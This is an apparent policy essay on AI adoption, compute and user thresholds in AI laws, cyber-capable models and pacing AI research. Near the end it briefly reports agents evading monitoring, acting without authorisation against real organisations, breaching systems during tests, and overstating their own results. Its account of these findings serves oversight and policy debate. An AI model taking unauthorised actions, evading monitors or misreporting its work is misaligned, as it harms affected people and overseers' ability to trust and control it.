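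This result is surprising, given how much models improved and how far prices fell over the period. New users may have hidden some progress, since beginners would lower the average even if experienced users were saving more time each month. The figures also rely on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI. Because people were asked how many extra hours they would have needed, anyone whom AI slowed down had little opportunity to report it.

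Even if users save only half the two hours a week they report, most are probably past the adoption threshold. At an assumed wage of $25, one hour a week is worth over $100 a month, several times the $20 assumed for a subscription. But the average worker is not a user. In November 2025, 59% of US workers did not use generative AI for their job at all. The people with most to gain have presumably started already, so the rest would not necessarily save as much time.

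Saving time also doesn't always earn money. A self-employed translator who finishes early can take on another client, but an employee may get more work for the same pay, and the employer gains only if the extra work is worth something. This may be why gains on individual tasks shrink so much at the level of the firm. According to The Productivity Institute, only 6% of firms get at least 5% of their profits from AI, and only one in four has changed how people work to make the most of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* does find that firms that use AI more broadly perform better commercially, but successful firms can also afford to experiment, so the link doesn't show that AI caused their success.

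The evidence on agents is thinner and less favourable. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet automate its jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a second test, in November 2026, of six models including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest on the market. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

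An agent doesn't have to match an employee to be worth using. If it produces a flawed draft for a dollar, and a researcher can correct it in an hour instead of spending four hours writing one, the researcher saves three hours. The benefit depends on how much time the agent saves the people who check its work. Epoch AI's tests show that agents can't replace its staff, but they don't show how much time agents would save.

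### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

The survey data support Narayanan and Kapoor's point that counting users makes AI's spread look faster than it is. Their critics answer that software has an advantage over machinery, because an improved chatbot reaches all its users the day it is released.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that better comparisons are social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades. It also objects that surveys of adults leave out the AI that firms build into their own software. This is a serious gap in the data. If a company uses a model to answer customers' emails automatically, no worker may report using AI for that task, even though the model affects the business more than a hundred employees occasionally asking a chatbot for synonyms would.

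Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people will have to do most of the work of fitting AI into a firm, as they did with electricity. The reply points out that models now write much of the surrounding software that the essay expected people to write by hand, and that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has written about 90% of its own code. If agents could do the rest of the work too, electricity would be a poor guide to how long adoption takes.

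Outside software development, there is little sign in the 2026 data that the average person has reached this point. Agent use is below 10% in almost every business function, according to Business Data Solutions' *Enterprise AI Adoption*, which summarises Stanford's AI Index. Two thirds of the US firms that use AI use it only to help workers with tasks, not to take tasks over. Much of what slows firms down also lies outside the software. An agent can write the code that connects two databases, but someone with authority still has to decide who may see the data and who answers for mistakes. Economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve much the same in November 2026, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

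So the critics are right that people have started using AI faster than they did the personal computer, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right so far about how deeply people use it. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But the evidence doesn't support their timetable of decades. Total time saved grew by about a third in a year. At that rate, it would reach 10% of working hours in roughly five years. That would be a large economic change, and it would happen well within the time many governments take to write and apply a major law.

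More users alone could not raise the total time saved to 10% of work hours. If every worker used AI and saved 5.7% of their hours, as users did in late 2025, the total would be 5.7%. Reaching 10% would require people to save more time each, through better models, more practice or reorganised work. Most of the survey data also end by May 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and before the stronger agents that followed. If those agents are handling integration themselves, the first clear sign in these surveys should be a rise in the hours saved per user.

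## Laws that count computing power and laws that count users

Results vary too much between surveys of AI use to determine when a law should apply, and legislators have mostly avoided using them. Legislators have instead chosen numbers that a company can find in its own records, such as the computation used to train a model, the company's revenue last year or the number of people who used its service in a month. Training compute serves as a capability threshold. A user count includes everyone who uses the product, whether or not they gain from it, so it isn't an adoption threshold.

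### Computing power in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for model developers on those whose products are "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Under the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, such a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

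The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). OpenAI's GPT-4 was probably the first model above that threshold, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can generate language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, one hundredth of the threshold for high impact capabilities.

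Developers of models with systemic risk have four extra duties, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law:

- They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale and use.
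- They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.
- They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

Developers can show that they comply by following an official code of practice. Formal European standards would give them firmer legal protection, but the Commission had not yet requested any for these models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

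A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The compute figure therefore mostly determines who has to produce the evidence. The developer has to show why a model above 10²⁵ should be excluded, while the Commission needs a reason to include one below it.

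### Computing power and revenue in California and New York

California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, would have required developers of models above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Critics objected that falling costs would bring more and more models over the threshold, so legislators added a condition that the training compute had cost at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote in response, advised legislators not to rely on training compute alone.

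The law that followed, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and uses both compute and revenue to decide which rules apply to a company. A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, is a "frontier developer". It must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the company and its affiliates also earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

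New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same two tests. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The revenue test spares small firms, but it also makes part of each law depend on use. An AI start-up earns $500 million only after many customers pay for its product. By Dario Amodei's revenue figures, a law like SB 53 would have treated Anthropic as a large developer only from 2025. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could train an equally capable model without having to publish a safety framework. An established technology company would have to publish one for its first frontier model, because its income from other products counts too.

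### How EU law counts users

The AI Act also considers reach. When the Commission decides whether to classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. As adopted in 2024, these include the number of registered end users and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The Act presumes such an impact once a developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, according to the copy of the annex on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

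The threshold of 10,000 business customers is low, and it refers to availability rather than use. On a literal reading, a model could meet it on the day a large cloud company adds the model to a catalogue with that many business customers, even if none of them tries it. But meeting this threshold has much less effect than passing 10²⁵ operations, because it satisfies only one criterion on a list, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model.

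It is unclear whether wide use alone could ever be enough for a model to count as a systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which suggests that a widely used but mediocre model falls outside it. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests the opposite, because it treats significant impact from reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, concludes that taking reach into account is legally feasible.

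Röttger and colleagues are concerned with harms that arise only when very many people use the same model. If a chatbot consistently argues against regulating AI, changing one user's mind makes no difference to politics, but a small effect on each of millions of users might. The same applies to a model that repeats gender stereotypes in stories or gives misleading answers about climate change. A model doesn't have to be at the frontier to cause these harms. They don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they consider these milder harms almost certain to be happening already. That confidence seems too high, because they explain how such harms could arise but don't measure how far any model has changed public opinion.

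A regulator would have to settle a lot before it could count users the way Röttger and colleagues propose. Companies that offer a model would report how many people sent it more than a certain number of requests each month. A company can count registered users fairly easily, but someone who uses a chatbot without an account may appear under several internet addresses. A business that connects its own product to a model counts as one user of the model, even if the product serves a million people, so that business would have to report its users too. Surveys wouldn't help much because few people know which version of a model they are using. Röttger and colleagues leave out people who run a model on their own computers, whom no company can count. They expect these people to be too few to matter for a threshold that would probably be in the millions.

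The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, has a simpler test. Services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU can face extra duties. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the law, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

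By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses, including those to elections, fundamental rights, public security, minors and users' mental health. It must also pay for independent audits, publish a record of the advertisements it shows and give approved researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that researchers are already using the same right of access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. These duties are fairly well suited to the harms that Röttger and colleagues describe, and better suited than a rule on protecting a model from theft would be.

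The designation also shows how awkward it is to count the users of a product that does many things. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that this figure leaves out many people who use ChatGPT without searching the web, and that it is unclear how far the new duties cover ordinary chat. They think the chat function may qualify as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If it doesn't, the law could cover a question about vaccines when ChatGPT searches the web for the answer but not when it answers without searching.

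Since the 2026 amendments, a company's number of users can also change which authority supervises its AI under the AI Act, even though the Act's main test for models is computing power. The AI Office now oversees AI systems that are part of designated very large platforms and search engines, or that are such services themselves, with some exceptions, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

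### Why a fixed compute line misses capable models

A given amount of money buys more capability each year. Pilz and colleagues attribute this to better chips, which provide more operations per dollar, and better training methods, which get more performance out of each operation. Training a program to recognise images at a set accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and developers who could already reach it can achieve higher performance with the same money (the performance effect).

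An invented example shows how better methods and cheaper computing undermine a fixed computing threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability, such as finding serious flaws in software, first requires 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Better methods halve that requirement every year, and the price of an operation halves every two years. A large laboratory spends $100 million on each training run, a mid-sized firm $5 million and a university group $500,000.

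| | At the start | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed for the capability | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 × 10²⁴ |
| Cost of training to that level | $20 million | $2.5 million | $312,500 |
| Who can afford it | The laboratory | The laboratory and the firm | All three |
| Is such a model above 10²⁵? | Yes | No | No |
| Operations the laboratory can buy | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ |

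At the start, the law covers every model with the capability. After two years, the firm can train such a model with half the computation at which the law applies, and after four years the university group can too. By then the laboratory is far ahead, because it can buy four times as many operations as at the start, and each achieves as much as 16 did then.

A fixed computing threshold therefore works best when a capability first appears, because the developers who spend most usually reach it first. This could give a government time to prepare before smaller developers catch up, but it doesn't help track them once they do. There are also exceptions to this order. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, needed only about 10²⁰ operations to train, and Pilz and colleagues warn that specialised biological models could be dangerous without large training costs.

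The real situation is probably worse than the example suggests, because Pilz and colleagues assume that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Developers can also download open-weight models, the best of which are only months behind the frontier. The original developer of such a model may be above the threshold, but someone who downloads it doesn't have to pay for the original training.

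The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's guidance page *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the 10²⁵ figure as "currently under review", though the July 2026 text still contains it. The example shows why revising it is difficult, since no single threshold can cover every model with the original capability and also cover only the frontier. To keep covering every model with that capability as training methods improve, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to just under 1.25 × 10²⁴ after four years, which would bring in the university group. Covering only the frontier would instead mean raising it as training runs grow, because even the mid-sized firm can by then buy 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

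Developers can also improve a model without using more computing power to train it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, released in the same month as Newsom's veto. The model performed better when it had more computing power to work through a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, did better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it would almost certainly have been exempt from SB 1047.

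Even adding up the training compute involves choices that a developer could exploit. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the compute used to generate artificial training data. It also isn't obvious whether the law should cover a model below the line if the developer built it using a better training method invented by a model above the line. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be above the line in New York and below it in California.

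### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies rather than to models or uses. Their sample law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and it would regulate the company's conduct as a whole. They compare this with banking, where a safe product can become risky if the bank's own procedures fail. A new drug, by contrast, doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs individually.

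Some of the risks they have in mind have little to do with the properties of any one model. A spy could steal a training method from a laboratory with poor security. An employee could sabotage its safety systems. A developer could also run hundreds of small models together, each below a compute threshold, and produce a system more dangerous than one large model. A law that regulates companies could cover all of these. It would also be easier to keep up to date, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do.

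The best argument for their proposal is that a company can't escape a spending threshold by testing its models less. A law that applied as soon as a developer found a dangerous capability would give developers a reason not to look for one.

Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of thresholds based on companies. They note that major AI developers can have few employees, and that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built influential models while it was still small. A general threshold for company size would also cover huge firms from other industries that are only trying out AI. A threshold based on AI research spending avoids the second problem and part of the first, but not the access effect. In the example above, the mid-sized firm can reach the dangerous capability after two years for $5 million, which is 1/200 of Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. Their rule would track the frontier better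 than a fixed compute threshold, but it would be just as likely to miss a cheap copy.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on uses can burden adoption more than rules on models. Their main evidence is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users (except small businesses) to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected a consumer's access to services or work. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that, on their reading, a business might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the ad.

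The burden could be large mainly because there are so many users. Suppose ten developers each spend $10 million complying with a rule on models, for a total of $100 million. If a million firms each spend just $900 complying with a rule on uses, the total is $900 million. If firms need a separate assessment for each task, the rule on uses also discourages them from trying AI on small tasks, which is how many workers seem to discover what it is good for. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect senior managers to take control of decisions about where to use AI, leaving employees less freedom to experiment.

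This prediction is about a bill that never took effect and whose definition was unusually broad. A narrow rule, such as one covering only the final decision on a loan, would cost much less. It would also address harms that a model's developer can't see, because the bank chooses what information to give the system and what to do with its answer. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, most of which apply from December 2027, will provide better evidence. But Ball and Ramakrishnan are clearly right that the user is the wrong person to regulate for dangers that training builds into a model. A firm that buys access to a model has little chance of discovering that the model deceives people.

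### When each number becomes known

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that fits the law's purpose, then asking when it can be measured and whether outsiders can check it. The table shows when each test discussed so far can be applied.

| What the law counts | Where it appears | When the developer knows it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act | Before training | Efficient models, and abilities gained after training |
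| Yearly revenue | SB 53, RAISE Act | After the year ends | Capable models from firms with little income |
| Yearly spending on AI research | Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | When it sets its budget | Cheap copies of known capabilities |
| Results of capability tests | AI Act | After training | Abilities that nobody tested for |
| Number of users | Annex XIII, Digital Services Act | Usually after release | Dangerous models with few users |

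Developers need to know about some duties early, because they can't, for example, take more care over training data after training has finished. Compute is the only number in the table that lets a developer know in advance whether a particular model will be covered, and a small firm can be fairly sure that its model won't be. Cloud companies can sometimes check the figure from their own records. These are good reasons to use compute as Bommasani and colleagues suggest, as an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

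Laws that count users can apply to a product very late. ChatGPT's new duties will begin more than four years after OpenAI released it, although part of the delay came from deciding whether a chatbot was a search engine. These laws also rely on companies to report their own numbers. Bommasani and colleagues warn about this kind of arrangement, citing research on an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies judge whether it covered them, which may have left the rule with little effect.

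For an established company, though, the delay can be short. When OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT, the new model can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, and the company knows this beforehand. A law could therefore count a new model's expected users based on the product it will go into. This would let regulators impose duties before release on the models that most people will use, including cheap ones that fall below any compute threshold. It wouldn't work for a start-up whose product unexpectedly becomes popular, or for an open-weight model that spreads through thousands of other companies' products.

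Counting users also makes sense only if harm grows with the number of people exposed. That is a reasonable assumption for political bias or the effect of chatbots on teenagers. It fails for a model that can break into computer networks, because one capable attacker may be enough to cause the harm. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to people working in cybersecurity, the model would have been far below a threshold of 45 million users, and it could have stayed there indefinitely without becoming less capable.

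## Risks that arrive before wide use

Anthropic first released Claude Mythos to only about 50 organisations, as Claude Mythos Preview. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the April 7, 2026 announcement, in which Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected other developers to reach the same abilities soon and doubted that all of them would be careful. It restricted access so that software makers could repair their products first.

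Anthropic's model became good at finding security flaws even though the company had not set out to build a hacking tool. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, this ability comes from the model's general skill with code, because a model that can understand and change complex software can also find and fix the flaws in it. If that is right, developers can't easily make a much better programming assistant without also making a better attacker.

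Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need tools this good, so the programme had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

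Access has since widened. Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two forms, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit its work in risky areas. Only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which keeps its abilities in those areas. The US government suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through export controls, which it later lifted.

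### How many flaws did defenders fix?

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, but outsiders cannot count how many they fixed. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own software without reporting the fixes to Anthropic's public records (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Those records cover only the flaws that Anthropic itself found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

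| What is counted | Date in 2026 | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | May 22 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | November 2 | 5,087 | 629 |
| All findings in Anthropic's public ledger | November 2 | 37,966 | 217 |

The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures for reported flaws come from Anthropic (2026). The ledger count comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company. The two November counts of fixes differ by a factor of almost three. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a flaw as patched once a repair follows its report. Only 7,349 of the ledger's findings had been made public by November, so its count of 217 probably leaves out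 fixes that are still confidential. That makes it a poor measure of what Glasswing achieved.

Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. The number of reported but unfixed flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of fixing, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them, even if nobody reported another one. Some of the reports will turn out to be trivial or wrong, so the real backlog is smaller.

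People can't check possible software flaws as fast as AI finds them. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service scans projects that opt in, and VulnCheck objects that it leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine.

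VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But attacks would also be rare if defenders had repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them.

### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI matched the cyberattack ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated company networks. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was the second, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the two as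 similarly capable. The simulated network was small and weakly defended, and nobody was monitoring it for intruders.

By December, newer models could do much more. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The price of Mythos has also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text sent to the model) for the preview to $8 for the stronger Mythos 5.2.

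AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and again nobody was defending the network. The security company Irregular found clearer limits in its own tests, some of which use real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the top category. Still, AISI thinks both Astra models meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber ability. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit new flaws in many well-defended systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets.

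The main concern for defenders is when a model as capable as Mythos Preview will become available without safeguards. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. If that lag also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step. In June, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

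Attackers are already using open models, though not for anything very advanced. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The attackers used cheap open models and illegally resold access to other models. They exploited only known weaknesses, so finding unknown flaws faster would not have stopped them. Installing existing updates and controlling passwords would have protected organisations much better.

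### What to do before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, but thinks trying to permanently stop dangerous models from spreading would be a mistake. She wants governments and companies to make the most of the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. As with compute thresholds, a policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on a few very expensive systems, but a policy aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year.

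She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and factories. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI ability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner would lengthen the buffer by having developers delay the wide release of a capability and researchers predict it earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. Governments and companies then have to use the time, for instance by helping operators of power and water systems improve their security, or by checking who orders synthetic DNA and preparing to make vaccines quickly. Toner doesn't claim that this will work if AI advances very fast or if several new threats arrive at once. She also excludes the risk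 that people lose control of AI systems.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a more detailed way to compare such measures by dividing the route to harm into five steps. The table applies these steps to a criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital.

| Step | What a society can do about it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Change what models can do | Train models to refuse such requests |
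| Diffusion | Limit who can use them | Give the strongest models only to vetted defenders |
| Use | Make misuse harder or riskier | Catch and prosecute attackers |
| Initial harm | Stop the attack from succeeding | Install security updates quickly |
| Impact | Limit the damage | Keep backups and paper procedures |

The first two rows concern AI models and who has them. The other three are what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation, which reduces the harm from a given level of diffusion. They compare the first approach to cutting carbon emissions and adaptation to preparing for a warmer climate, and they want both.

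Adaptation, such as better defences, becomes more important as a capability spreads. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups have a certain model, 5% of them attack a hospital each year, 20% of the attacks succeed and each success costs $10 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. Denying the model to 500 groups would halve the damage, as would defences that halve the success rate. Now suppose that two years later 10,000 groups would have the model if nobody restricted it. Keeping it from 500 of them would prevent only 5% of the damage, but the defences would still prevent half, provided that attackers hadn't found a way around them.

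### Resilience or nonproliferation?

In their 2026 reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concede that an attacker can skip slow organisational adoption. An attacker can also profit from much less accurate AI. The minimum accuracy at which AI pays is (c + L) ÷ (B + L), where c is the cost of each attempt, B is the gain from a success and L is the loss from a failure. If a criminal could gain $1 million from an attack, pays $168 per attempt and loses nothing by failing, one success in about 6,000 attempts is enough to break even. If a hospital lets AI install security updates, and each use costs $10, a good update is worth $500 and one that stops the hospital's computers costs $20,000, the AI has to be right about 98% of the time.

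Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, has also warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The adoption threshold therefore matters here too, because attackers can pass it early while the hospitals, schools and small firms they attack are still waiting for AI to become reliable enough to help them.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, such as testing the security of hospitals and power grids and paying experts to report flaws. They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain a capability, because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium that inspectors could control. Governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps approve every release, and one cheaper training method could still make these controls ineffective. They point out that programs that find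 flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and that free access to them mostly helped defenders.

Thompson thinks AI's dangers justify stronger action because its abilities can surprise even the people who build it. Kapoor and Narayanan say he would accept rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous, but object that he doesn't say which restrictions he wants or where they would end. Their objection is fair, but it doesn't address his point about surprise. AISI spent five months building the network that both Astra models defeated on their first attempt, and its chief executive had expected it to last much longer. A society can't prepare a specific defence against an ability that specialists don't expect, although backups and emergency plans help with many kinds of attack.

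On cybersecurity, the evidence from Glasswing supports Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about nonproliferation, because Anthropic's restrictions could not stop OpenAI from building a similar model within weeks. But the evidence is also discouraging for resilience. Well-funded companies with free access to the best model found flaws much faster than open-source maintainers could repair them. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about hospitals and schools, which have far less money and expertise, and they acknowledge that the US government has done little to help them. If that continues, a few months' delay may do more good than a better policy that nobody carries out.

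The dispute is over permanent controls rather than limited delays. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and Toner supports limited delays for the same reason. The case for longer delays is probably stronger in biology. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, warn that attackers there may have such an advantage that defenders can't protect against them well even with better models. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can control without restricting AI.

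### When the developer is the first user

An AI developer can use a new model for its own research before anyone outside the company has access to it. It doesn't need to negotiate a contract, its staff know the model well, and even a small improvement in research may be worth a great deal to it. The developer can therefore find the model worth using long before an ordinary firm does.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to Infobae's October 2026 report on a securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September.

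If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. These figures therefore don't mean that research has become several times faster. If Claude did 50% of the work, research would be twice as fast, and at 90% it would be ten times as fast. Supervision takes time too, so the real gain is smaller. If the share keeps rising, each equal increase would add more speed than the one before.

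Epoch AI found much weaker results when it asked models to come up with something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether they could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' reports also overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method.

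Both sets of results can be true. Much of AI research is writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, and a model can lead a lot of that work without having the best ideas. Epoch AI's test is better evidence against fully automated research than against a large speed-up. Even a moderate speed-up would bring the next dangerous capability sooner and leave everyone else less time to prepare for it.

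A model can also cause harm while people are still testing it. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. No customers were involved in these incidents, so counting users would not have helped predict them.

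Outsiders can find weaknesses in how companies monitor their models. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, describes how two researchers spent three weeks examining OpenAI's system and found several ways an agent could avoid it. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company has since started doing so for its most capable models.

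### A wait before the next model

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the laboratories, and that lets the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

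The wait would set a developer's research back by less than its full length, because researchers could keep working with the older model. If the new model would have let them work 10% faster, a 90-day wait would set them back about eight days. If it would have let them work three times as fast, they would lose 60 days. The delay would therefore be longest for the models that could speed up research most, which are also the ones outsiders have the best reason to examine before use.

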